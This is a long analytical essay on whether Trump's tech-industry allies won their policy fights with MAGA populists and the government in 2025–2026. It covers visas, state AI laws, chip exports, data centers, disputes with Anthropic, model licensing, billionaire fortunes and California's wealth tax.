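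DOGE's defenders point out that the civilian workforce shrank faster than under any recent president, and that Congress made some of DOGE's cuts permanent in July 2025 by canceling about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting. They count this as success because they wanted a smaller government, whatever the effect on the budget. DOGE also fixed some things that critics had complained about for decades. Federal employees' retirement papers used to pass by hand through an office in an old Pennsylvania mine, and Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb who joined DOGE, helped move applications online. Trump's original order described this kind of work, and Gebbia had relevant skills.

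Hassen told Dwoskin that DOGE's staff had thought hard about what they were doing and that he would gladly do it again. Musk was less enthusiastic in a December 2025 podcast interview, where he called DOGE "somewhat successful" and said that, given the choice again, he would have worked on his companies instead.

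## Who won when tech firms and populists disagreed

DOGE is a case of one tech leader in one unusual job, but tech companies have also fought over specific policies with MAGA populists, the part of Trump's coalition that puts workers, borders and hostility to elites first. If populism mainly protects tech owners, they should have won the disputes over things they need, such as hiring foreign engineers and avoiding state AI laws.

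### Visas for skilled workers

Bannon's quarrel with Musk over H-1B visas was part of a wider dispute between tech companies and populists. The visas last three to six years, and Congress allows 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Tech companies rely heavily on the program and wanted to keep or expand it, while many populists believed companies used it to replace Americans with cheaper staff.

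The dispute began on December 22, 2024, when Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as an AI adviser. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist close to Trump, attacked the choice because Krishnan had called for lifting some limits on green cards, which let foreigners live in the country permanently. Ramaswamy replied that American culture had "venerated mediocrity over excellence", and Musk promised to "go to war" over the visas. On December 28 Trump told the *New York Post* that he had always liked them. Musk had won, although that weekend he also called the program broken and suggested making hiring from abroad much more expensive.

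On September 19, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), that required employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition. Employers had typically paid between $2,000 and $5,000. Trump said companies had exploited the program to "replace, rather than supplement, American workers".

The fee did less harm to tech companies than its size suggests. It generally did not apply to standard renewals or to foreigners already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers. *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) reports that few employers paid it. On June 8, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down as a tax that Congress had never authorized, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. The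 companies got this relief through a lawsuit by Trump's opponents, twenty Democratic state attorneys general.

In August the Trump administration proposed a permanent fee of $103,265 for every petition under the annual caps, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). The fee would seem to cover the foreign graduates whom Trump's proclamation had exempted. If employers filled all 85,000 places at that price, they would pay almost $8.8 billion a year. In September Trump extended his original order for another year while the appeals continued, and he ordered closer scrutiny of companies accused of laying off Americans while hiring H-1B workers, as Pavithran reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*.

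The administration then acted against individual companies, suspending eight of them from sponsoring workers for green cards on October 8, 2026, according to The News International's *Vance says Microsoft replaced laid-off workers with foreign hires* (2026). Walker (2026) reported in *Trump's foreign worker crackdown comes for Microsoft, Adobe, IT firms* that the eight included Microsoft, Adobe and several IT firms. Vance announced Microsoft's suspension himself, and the administration accused the company of fraud, according to PBS News' *Vance says Microsoft is being suspended from green card program* (2026).

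The suspension did not cover H-1B visas (Scribner 2026, *H-1B visas aren't suspended. Here's what Vance is really targeting*). But an engineer on an H-1B visa normally needs a green card to stay beyond six years, and usually needs an employer to sponsor the application. Someone at Microsoft whose visa runs out in 2028 might therefore look for a job elsewhere now. Microsoft's president responded that "we should all be worried" (Hale 2026, *'We should all be worried'*). At the end of November, *IBM Pulls Back on H-1B Visas Amid Trump Crackdown* (Ben Smith 2026) reported that IBM was ending visa and green card sponsorship for most of its consulting jobs.

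The suspensions are harder for a defender of the shield theory to dismiss than the original fee, which could be called a gesture that cost companies little. It is also hard to dismiss that Vance announced them, because he had worked for Thiel and called himself a member of both tribes. However, none of the companies Walker names belonged to a leader of the tech right, and Microsoft's executives had not campaigned for Trump. A narrower version of the theory, in which Trump protects his friends but not the whole industry, could still be true.

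It is also unclear how much American workers gained. Pavithran reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, and other large users of the visa program have moved to expand in India. Populists won most of the argument over visas, but some of the jobs they wanted for Americans may have gone abroad.

### State AI laws

Many AI companies and investors wanted federal preemption, which would block states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. They argued that complying with 50 sets of rules is expensive and would slow the United States in its competition with China. Bannon, Hawley and other populists answered that Congress had passed almost no AI rules, so blocking the states would leave the companies with hardly any to follow.

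In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Republican governors objected. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a five-year version, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The industry clearly lost, but the margin exaggerates how isolated it was, because senators who had promoted the ban, including Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

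Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump gave them part of what they wanted in an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) cites the order as an example of "blatant industry capture".

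The order favored the industry, but a president cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had just twice refused to pass a statute that would have made this easy. A state willing to go to court and risk its broadband money can keep its law. For a company deciding whether to comply, the order mainly added uncertainty.

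The companies' terms got worse with each new proposal in Congress. The 2025 ban would have required almost nothing of AI developers in return. On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains. The bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported, and labor unions and consumer groups opposed it.

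By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company that had hoped in 2025 for ten years with few rules could now get preemption only by accepting federal power over its products. No such law had passed by the November elections.

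Populists share the credit for blocking preemption with Democrats, governors of both parties, unions and child safety groups, who would probably have fought it hard even without Bannon. But Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, so the industry could have won a party-line vote in 2025 if its populist allies had accepted preemption.

### AI chips for China

Tech leaders disagreed about chip exports. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, wanted to sell to China and argued that Chinese companies would otherwise build their own chips and win customers elsewhere. Sacks made a similar case inside the White House. Amodei wanted tighter controls because he thought the chips would help an authoritarian rival develop dangerous AI. Bannon also wanted tighter controls, though his concern was mainly about China.

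According to China-US Focus, the "Silicon Valley right" is the strongest supporter of an American technology blockade against China. That description fits investors who sell weapons to the Pentagon better than it fits Sacks, who was the tech right's most senior representative in the White House and argued for more technology sales.

Trump's policy moved toward Huang's position during 2025. In April the government began requiring Nvidia to have a license to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on unsold stock and purchase commitments. Huang lobbied the president in person, and in July the administration said it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. On December 8 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to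 approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent.

Nvidia also benefited in other markets. In May 2025 the administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which Joe Biden's government had written to control exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The new administration promised a replacement but had not decided what form it would take, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Jenner & Block. Bills to tighten chip controls advanced in Congress with support from both parties, but none had become law by September 2026.

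Trump allowed the exports that the populists had most wanted to stop, which was their clearest defeat and also a defeat for Amodei. Huang, who had not campaigned for Trump in 2024, won by offering the government money and persuading a president who likes to make deals. Public anger at migrants or universities had little to do with his success.

### Tariffs and electronics

Populists wanted high tariffs to bring factories back to the United States. Most tech companies build their products in Asia and wanted low tariffs. Musk said in April 2025 that he hoped for free trade with Europe, and he called Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, "dumber than a sack of bricks".

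Trump went ahead with the tariffs, and by April 10 the total rate on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent. The next day his administration exempted smartphones, computers, chips and some other electronics from most of the tariffs, leaving a rate of 20 percent. For a laptop imported from China for $600, the tariff fell from $870 to $120. Makers of toys and furniture got no such exemption.

In August Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on imported chips but said companies building in the United States would not have to pay it. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, stood next to him, having just promised to invest another $100 billion in the country. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorize them, and he turned to other laws to replace those tariffs.

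Populists therefore got the policy, while electronics companies escaped much of its cost. Apple did better than Musk, who never got the free trade with Europe he wanted, even though he had spent far more on Trump than Cook had. Patrimonialism fits this outcome better than the idea that Trump simply repays his largest donors, since Cook won his exemption by pleasing the president in person.

### Data centers

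AI companies wanted land, electricity and permits quickly for data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run their models. Trump has supported the companies since his second day in office, when he hosted OpenAI and its partners as they announced plans to spend up to $500 billion. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up federal permits. In August 2026 he wrote on social media that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

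Bannon has publicly backed a proposal by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban new data centers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*. Both camps worry about electricity and water use, job losses, surveillance and the power of big tech companies. The proposal has made little progress in Congress. In early September, Sanders's bill had no Senate co-sponsors, and 14 Democrats supported the House version.

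Opponents have had more success in the states. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both promoted data centers for their economic benefits, but by September 2026 they had moved to pause or restrict some projects. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) describes a backlash that turned candidates of both parties into AI skeptics, partly because residents felt that the industry was taking away their communities' control over local affairs.

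A governor can delay a project, but a company can often build it in another state. AI companies are still winning on data centers as long as Washington supports them and enough states want the investment. Weigel's evidence suggests this could change, and faster than with chip exports, because governors and county officials can refuse a permit without Trump's agreement.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

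In three other disputes, the federal government used its power against AI companies, and populist voters played little part. Two of the disputes began with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, had supported Harris.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $800 million in total with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI to explore military uses of AI. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Hegseth demanded permission for any lawful use. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally applies this label to suppliers that a foreign enemy could use to sabotage American systems. The label threatened Anthropic's business with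 every company that does military work.

Anthropic sued, and on March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's decision. Both the rulings and the industry's support were therefore more mixed than Slobodian suggested when he told Gultasli that courts had ruled against the Pentagon and that other tech firms had rallied behind Anthropic because they wanted a collective say in how governments use their products.

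This case counts against the idea that tech companies control the government, since the Pentagon tried to cut off Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI developers, for insisting on a contract term. But it also shows that the companies have some power, because the Pentagon could turn to Anthropic's rivals only if at least one of them agreed.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and calls the ban chaotic. Anthropic withdrew both models from the market, and the government let them return on July 1.

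The legal basis was doubtful. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this is hard to apply to a model's answers, which do not exist until someone asks a question. The Commerce Department has itself said that potential access is not enough to count as an export. The department could in principle have restricted the models by adding them to its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered them was part of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. Trump's administration had withdrawn that rule a year earlier to help the industry, which left it with a weaker legal tool when it wanted to control a model.

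The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says officials acted because of security fears. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the government's method "arbitrary" and made up after the fact. The administration's earlier fight with Anthropic made it reasonable to suspect a grudge, but that suspicion weakened when the government then held back a model from OpenAI, whose chief executive was on much better terms with Trump.

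### Access to models before release

A few days before the Anthropic ban, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong forum discussion, notes that Trump had declined to sign an almost identical text with a 90-day review because he thought it regulated too much. One participant considered the final order a fairly major win for officials worried about safety and a significant loss for Sacks and others who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible.

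The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security argued that Trump could not have imposed it without a law from Congress, and that courts would have blocked any attempt. Within weeks, though, the framework looked less voluntary. OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. The company said this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the restricted release that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry and had not singled out Anthropic in June.

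The administration finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Foundation for American Innovation had concluded in June that the order amounted to compulsory licensing. A company that has seen the government remove a rival's product overnight has a strong reason to cooperate, even if cooperation is formally voluntary.

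Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone decides its future case by case. Bannon got something like the executive action on AI he had called for, but security officials seem to have had more influence than populists. Because the government keeps the framework secret, neither voters nor independent experts can check it. This arrangement is closer to technocracy than anything else in these disputes, because specialists inside the government assess the models. Yet no law gives those specialists independent authority, and the president can overrule them.

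### Counting the outcomes

| Dispute | What tech leaders wanted | What MAGA populists wanted | Outcome by late 2026 | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled-worker visas | Keep or expand them | Restrict or abolish them | Courts blocked the $100,000 fee; the government suspended eight companies' green card sponsorship | Populists |
| State AI laws | A federal law to block them | Leave states free to regulate | Congress refused; Trump ordered lawsuits against states | Populists |
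| AI chips for China | Nvidia: sell them; Anthropic: restrict them | Stop the sales | Trump allowed sales for a share of the revenue | Nvidia |
| Tariffs | Low tariffs or exemptions | High tariffs | High tariffs, with exemptions for electronics | Neither |
| Data centers | Build quickly | Stop or slow construction | Federal support; some states paused projects | AI companies |
| Supply-chain designation | Anthropic: keep its limits on military use | No common position | Courts divided | Unsettled |
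| Export controls on Claude | Anthropic: keep its models on sale | No common position | Anthropic withdrew two models for almost three weeks | Government |
| Access before release | No compulsory review | Stricter rules | Companies submit to a "voluntary" review | Government |

Of the five disputes between tech companies and populists, each side is ahead in two, and they split the fifth. The government won two of its three disputes with AI companies. Across all eight, tech companies are clearly ahead in only two, and Nvidia won one of those over another tech leader's objections.

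The count depends on how the disputes are grouped. If the visa quarrel of December 2024, the fee and the green card suspensions count as three disputes, and the Senate vote and Trump's order on state laws as two, tech companies lead the populists by four to three. Counting by money would favor the companies more. Even the proposed visa fee would cost all employers less than $9 billion a year, while OpenAI and its partners alone planned to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. But an AI company that feared strict state laws or a federal licensing system might consider those its most important losses, and nobody can yet estimate their cost.

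A list of disputes also leaves out what tech leaders got with little opposition. Populists made little effort to stop Trump from repealing Biden's AI safety rules on his first day in office or from signing a law in July 2025 that favored the cryptocurrency industry. Including these would make tech companies look more successful, but they are weak evidence of who wins when interests conflict.

This choice explains much of the disagreement among commentators. The economics writer Noah Smith (2025) argued in *The Tech Right is not succeeding* that members of the movement were making "little headway on their policy objectives" because those objectives did not match the public mood or the priorities of Trump's loyalists and activists. He compared the tech right to 1930s businessmen who complained about the New Deal in private clubs. His main evidence was Musk's record at DOGE.

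Smith wrote in May 2025, before almost all the outcomes in the table. The Senate vote, the visa fee and the green card suspensions later fit his verdict, but the chip sales and the order against state AI laws did not. His explanation has held up better, because tech leaders did worst where they wanted something that both the public and Trump's base disliked, and best where Trump himself wanted the investment or the revenue.

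Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump* concluded the opposite, that the industry had received "almost everything they want from Washington and more". Ehrett similarly complained that tech priorities dominated. UnHerd claimed more narrowly that Musk and Thiel had won the government contracts they wanted. These writers were mostly considering money, contracts and light regulation, whereas Smith was judging a political program. A company can prosper under a government that rejects its founder's ideas about immigration and trade.

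The light regulation has held up worst, since the government now reviews leading AI models before the public can use them. Nepal News' *The Tech-MAGA Breakup Is Coming* (2026) predicted that the alliance would fail because populists want to restore an old order of work and community, while the tech right expects AI to make many people economically redundant. The disputes over visas, state laws and data centers fit that prediction, but those over Anthropic and OpenAI do not, because the companies' opponent was the administration they had hoped would leave them alone.

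The strong version of the shield theory fits the record worst. Its supporters would have expected populists to lose on foreign engineers and state AI laws, but populists are ahead on both. A weaker version, in which Trump protects the parts of the industry that bring him investment, revenue or personal loyalty, fits the outcomes on chips, tariffs and data centers. But in that version, Trump decides which owners get protection and can withdraw it.

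## Whether the alliance made tech leaders richer and more powerful

Trump's tech allies could lose disputes over visas and state laws and still get much richer while he was president. Musk did, but an AI boom also enriched people who had opposed Trump, so Musk's gains alone don't prove that the alliance made him richer. Wealth is also different from control, because a founder can lose hundreds of billions of dollars and keep all his shareholder votes in his company.

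### Fortunes from 2024 to 2026

Musk was worth $245 billion in August 2024, the month after he endorsed Trump, according to the Bloomberg Billionaires Index (Fortune, 2024). By the end of the year, he was worth $442.1 billion (Fortune, 2024). A year later, a new valuation of SpaceX raised his wealth by $168 billion overnight, to more than $600 billion (Burleigh, 2025).

SpaceX went public on June 12, 2026. It raised $75 billion, the most any company had raised in a public offering, according to Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $150, and Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Becomes World’s First Trillionaire After SpaceX IPO* (2026) put Musk's fortune at almost $1.05 trillion. The shares closed just above $161, which made the company worth about $2.1 trillion. Jamaica Gleaner's *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk a trillionaire*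 (2026) explained that investors were betting on satellites, AI and data centers in orbit despite billions in losses.

The price soon slumped. By late July Musk had lost more than $600 billion from his peak, which is more than anyone else on Bloomberg's list had ever owned, according to The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). On October 5 he gained $65 billion in a day and was worth $1.04 trillion. In early December his fortune was above $900 billion, NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) reported. SpaceX and Tesla shares make up more than 98 percent of his fortune, so any estimate of how much he has gained depends on the date.

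The next table uses Forbes estimates, which aren't directly comparable with Bloomberg's because the two calculate fortunes differently. The 2026 figures come from InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). The 2024 figures come from a copy of the Forbes list on the blog toyeenbalogun (2024) and from Gulf News' *Super billionaires, Musk, Ellison, Bezos, Arnault, Zuckerberg, Brin, Ballmer, Buffett, Page*.

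| Person | Relationship with Trump | December 2024 | December 1, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (SpaceX, Tesla) | Paid for much of his campaign | $330 billion | $890 billion | +170% |
| Larry Page (Google) | No public part in the 2024 campaign | $142 billion | $244 billion | +71% |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Lobbied him in office | $120 billion | $133 billion | +11% |
| Larry Ellison (Oracle) | Longtime ally | $227 billion | $150 billion | −34% |

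Ellison, co-founder of the database and cloud company Oracle, stood next to Trump in January 2025 to announce the $500 billion data center plan. He briefly became the world's richest person that September. Oracle's shares later fell, and *Oracle's Larry Ellison has fallen from the top 10 richest billionaires* (Burleigh, 2026) reported in November 2026 that he had dropped below three heirs to the Walmart fortune. Page did far better without campaigning for anyone. *Google's reclusive genius Larry Page storms to No. 2* (Hilotin) reported that his wealth rose by $30 billion in one month in late 2025 because of Alphabet's gains from AI.

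Four people are too few to prove much, and other dates would give different results. In a list that The Spokesman-Review (2026) published, Forbes estimated that Bezos had $224 billion and Zuckerberg $222 billion on March 1, 2026. By December, Bezos had $377 billion and Zuckerberg $218 billion. Both men had reconciled with Trump after the 2024 election, so their politics cannot explain why only Bezos gained.

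Musk's fortune did grow faster than the rest. By Bloomberg's estimates, Bezos, Page and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, had a combined $492 billion in August 2024 and $859 billion in early December 2026, an increase of 75 percent. Over the same period, Musk's fortune grew to more than three and a half times its earlier size. Something specific to Musk or his companies must explain the difference. It could be his friendship with the president, or his large stake in a rocket company that investors had come to see as an AI company.

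Anthropic's rise is the best reason for doubting that tech companies needed Trump's friendship. Amodei had supported Harris, and the company went to court against the Pentagon. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. The Associated Press reported that it went public on November 19, 2026, raised about $81 billion, breaking SpaceX's record, and ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Its value had grown about 28-fold in twenty months. SpaceX's value grew sixfold between December 2024, when a sale of insiders' shares valued it at $350 billion, and its first day on the stock market. Part of each increase came from new capital or, at SpaceX, from absorbing Musk's AI company. These cases show that a rising fortune is not evidence of political favor, but SpaceX might still have grown more slowly without the alliance.

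### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare each of Trump's tech allies with a rival who sells similar products, over the same period, and check how fast each one's company was growing before the alliance began.

Suppose two firms each sold $1 billion of software to the military in 2024. By 2026 the firm whose founder backed Trump sells $1.8 billion and its rival sells $1.5 billion. The rival's growth suggests that rising demand alone would have added $500 million to the first firm's sales, so the alliance could account for the other $300 million. But if the first firm was already growing faster before the election, and that would have added another $200 million, the alliance could account for only $100 million. The founder's gain is his share of the profit on that $100 million, minus what he gave to the campaign and what he lost from customers who dislike his politics.

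Nobody can do this properly for Musk, because no other company is enough like SpaceX. A rough substitute is the stock market's reaction to the election. On November 6, 2024, investors learned who would be president but little new about AI or rockets. Tesla's shares rose almost 15 percent that day, compared with 2.5 percent for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Bloomberg estimated that Musk gained $26.5 billion that day, about 4 percent of what he gained between August 2024 and December 2026.

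That figure understates what investors thought Trump's victory was worth to Musk, because they already considered it likely. If they had put Trump's chances at 60 percent, the jump reflected only 40 percent of the full effect, which would be about $66 billion, or a tenth of Musk's total gain. The estimate also leaves out SpaceX, which was not publicly traded then. Its valuation rose from about $210 billion in mid-2024 to $350 billion that December, probably in part because of the election.

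Investors can also be wrong about politics. Tesla's share price more than halved between mid-December 2024 and March 10, 2025, when Musk was at the height of his power in Washington.

### Contracts for SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril

Musk's companies had benefited greatly from government funding long before he backed Trump. *The Washington Post* counted at least $38 billion in contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits over two decades, including at least $6.3 billion that governments committed in 2024, under Biden. Outsiders cannot fully compare this with later years because SpaceX builds spy satellites under classified contracts.

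In April 2025, while Musk was leading DOGE, the Space Force divided $13.7 billion of expected military launches among three companies. SpaceX got 28 missions worth $5.9 billion, United Launch Alliance got 19 worth $5.4 billion, and Bezos's Blue Origin got 7 worth $2.4 billion. That comes to about $210 million a mission for SpaceX, $280 million for United Launch Alliance and $340 million for Blue Origin. In the previous round, in 2020, the Air Force gave United Launch Alliance 60 percent of the missions. SpaceX's share grew, but its low prices could explain that without favoritism.

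Palantir's published figures allow a better test. Its sales to the US government rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $1.86 billion in 2025. That was growth of 55 percent, up from 30 percent the year before. Its sales to American businesses grew by 54 percent in 2024 and 109 percent in 2025. Growth roughly doubled in both markets, and few businesses would have bought the software to please Trump, so the faster growth in government sales doesn't by itself suggest a reward for loyalty. The comparison isn't perfect, because DOGE was canceling other companies' contracts at the time, and Palantir might have lost some of its own if it had been out of favor.

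Anduril, which makes drones and military software, is also close to the administration. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, raised money for Trump, and Thiel's venture capital firm is a major investor. The company's revenue had already doubled in 2024, to about $1 billion. In March 2026 the Army signed a ten-year agreement to buy up to $20 billion of its products. The Army had signed a similar agreement with Palantir in August 2025, for up to $10 billion. These amounts are ceilings, like those DOGE used to inflate its savings, and both agreements partly replaced existing contracts with the companies.

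Trump's allies sold more to the government after 2025, but their companies had already been growing quickly, and their products were in demand elsewhere. Favoritism may have helped slightly, but showing that would require evidence from particular decisions, such as an official choosing a worse bid.

### Dropped cases and the 2025 tax law

Federal agencies helped some tech companies by dropping cases against them. In February 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop a lawsuit that accused SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. The same month, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, dropped its case against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, in which Andreessen Horowitz was an early investor. Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of Trump, estimated in August 2025 that his administration had withdrawn or halted about a third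 of the investigations and cases it had inherited against tech companies.

However, friendship with Trump did not reliably end a case. Zuckerberg lobbied the president for a settlement before the government's antitrust trial of Meta in April 2025, but the trial went ahead, and a judge ruled in Meta's favor in November. Amazon paid $2.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a complaint that it had tricked customers into subscribing to Prime. The SEC continued throughout 2025 to pursue Musk over his late disclosure of the Twitter shares he bought in 2022.

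The cryptocurrency cases look more like help for the whole industry than favors for friends. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the payments company Ripple, gave more than $10 million to help elect Harris, yet the SEC also ended its long case against Ripple in August 2025, leaving a $125 million fine in place. But Ripple, too, had tried to win Trump over, giving almost $5 million to his inaugural fund. The dropped lawsuit against SpaceX is harder to explain as help for an industry, though the Justice Department had abandoned many civil rights cases against other employers.

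The tax and spending law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025 favored the rich. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that from 2026 to 2034, the poorest tenth of households would lose an average of about $1,200 a year, or 3.1 percent of their income, mainly because of cuts to Medicaid and food assistance. Households in the middle would gain between $800 and $1,200 a year, and the richest tenth would gain about $13,600, or 2.7 percent of their income.

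These figures fit plutocratic populism well, but they are weak evidence about tech leaders, because the richest tenth includes millions of doctors, managers and business owners. A billionaire's wealth grows mostly through shares, and he owes no income tax on the increase until he sells them. Tech owners probably gained more from the law's business provisions, which let companies deduct the full cost of equipment and domestic research immediately. Suppose a company with $10 billion in profit buys $5 billion of computers that it would otherwise deduct over five years. At a tax rate of 21 percent, deducting $5 billion in the first year instead of $1 billion lowers that year's tax bill by $840 million. The company pays most of this later, when it has no deductions left, but it can use the money in the meantime.

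This benefits any profitable company that builds data centers, whoever its founder supported. Scripps News (2026) listed "friendly fiscal policies" among the causes of billionaires' gains, along with AI and booming markets. The same law hurt Musk, Trump's biggest backer in the industry. It ended the tax credit for electric cars and removed the fines that had led other carmakers to buy emissions credits from Tesla.

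### How founders keep control

Founders often control public companies while owning only a minority of the shares, by keeping a special class of shares with extra votes. Meta's ordinary shares carry one vote each and its class B shares carry ten. In 2025 it had about 2.2 billion ordinary shares and 340 million class B shares, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's. He had about 3.4 billion of the 5.6 billion votes, or 61 percent, although he owned less than 14 percent of the company. He could keep the board even if every other shareholder voted to replace it. With ten votes a share, a founder needs only one-eleventh of the shares to have half the votes.

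Musk has similar control over SpaceX. Federal Communications Commission filings from before the company went public showed that he had about 42 percent of the company and 79 percent of the votes. The offering sold only about 4 percent of SpaceX, too little to end his majority even if each new share had carried as many votes as each of his. At Tesla every share has one vote, and Musk has had to bargain with the other shareholders. He said he wanted about 25 percent of the votes before he would develop AI and robots there. In November 2025 shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him another 12 percent of the company if Tesla meets very ambitious targets.

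Anthropic's founders use a different method, which *Fortune* described in October 2026. Through a holding company, the seven co-founders own one special share that carries a fixed 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the board, so issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing control. A separate trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board. The founders' power lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

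Trump's allies and opponents in the industry have therefore secured much the same control over their companies. Google and Facebook both had shares carrying ten votes each long before the tech right existed. The alliance cannot have created this control, but it can make the control more valuable if a founder's company takes over work that the government used to do.

Political favor matters more when an owner needs the government's permission to buy something. In August 2025, Ellison's son David took over Paramount, which owns the television network CBS, with federal regulators' approval. Weeks earlier, Paramount had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump. In January 2026, Oracle became one of three investors that each own 15 percent of TikTok's American business, in a deal that needed Trump's approval. Ellison's fortune shrank by a third between 2024 and 2026, but his family gained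 influence over what millions of Americans watch. Musk likewise kept all his votes at SpaceX despite his losses in the summer of 2026.

### California's billionaire tax

The most direct threat to tech fortunes in 2026 was California's Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. According to Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, a health workers' union proposed the tax mainly to replace money that hospitals and clinics were losing because of Trump's 2025 tax and spending law. The union expected it to raise $100 billion, while the state's nonpartisan analyst estimated "tens of billions".

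Brin led the opposition. He and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded a committee called Building a Better California, and Brin gave it $102 million (Michigan Public, 2026). In a single week of August, the investor John Doerr added $7.5 million and Larsen added $10 million (Mission Local, 2026). Thiel had already given $3 million to a business group's political arm (The Next Web, *Tech billionaires pour $120M into killing California's wealth tax*). In all, opponents raised $378.4 million, while supporters raised $33.5 million. The fight accounted for nearly half of all spending on California's ballot measures that year (Poston, 2026, *Who are the billionaires behind the $304 million effort*).

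Rogelberg (2026) calculated in *Google co-founder Sergey Brin has now spent $100 million* that Brin could have owed about $13 billion. The $102 million he spent was less than 1 percent of that. If the spending had only a 1 percent chance of changing the result, it would save him $130 million on average, more than he spent. A nurse who might benefit from a better-funded hospital has no comparable reason to give money. Brin gave a different motive, saying that his family had fled Soviet socialism and that he did not want California "to end up in the same place".

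Some billionaires also prepared to leave to avoid the tax. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the departure of six of them could reduce the measure's revenue by $27 billion, about a quarter of the expected total. Huang was an exception among the richest, saying in January that he was "perfectly fine" with paying.

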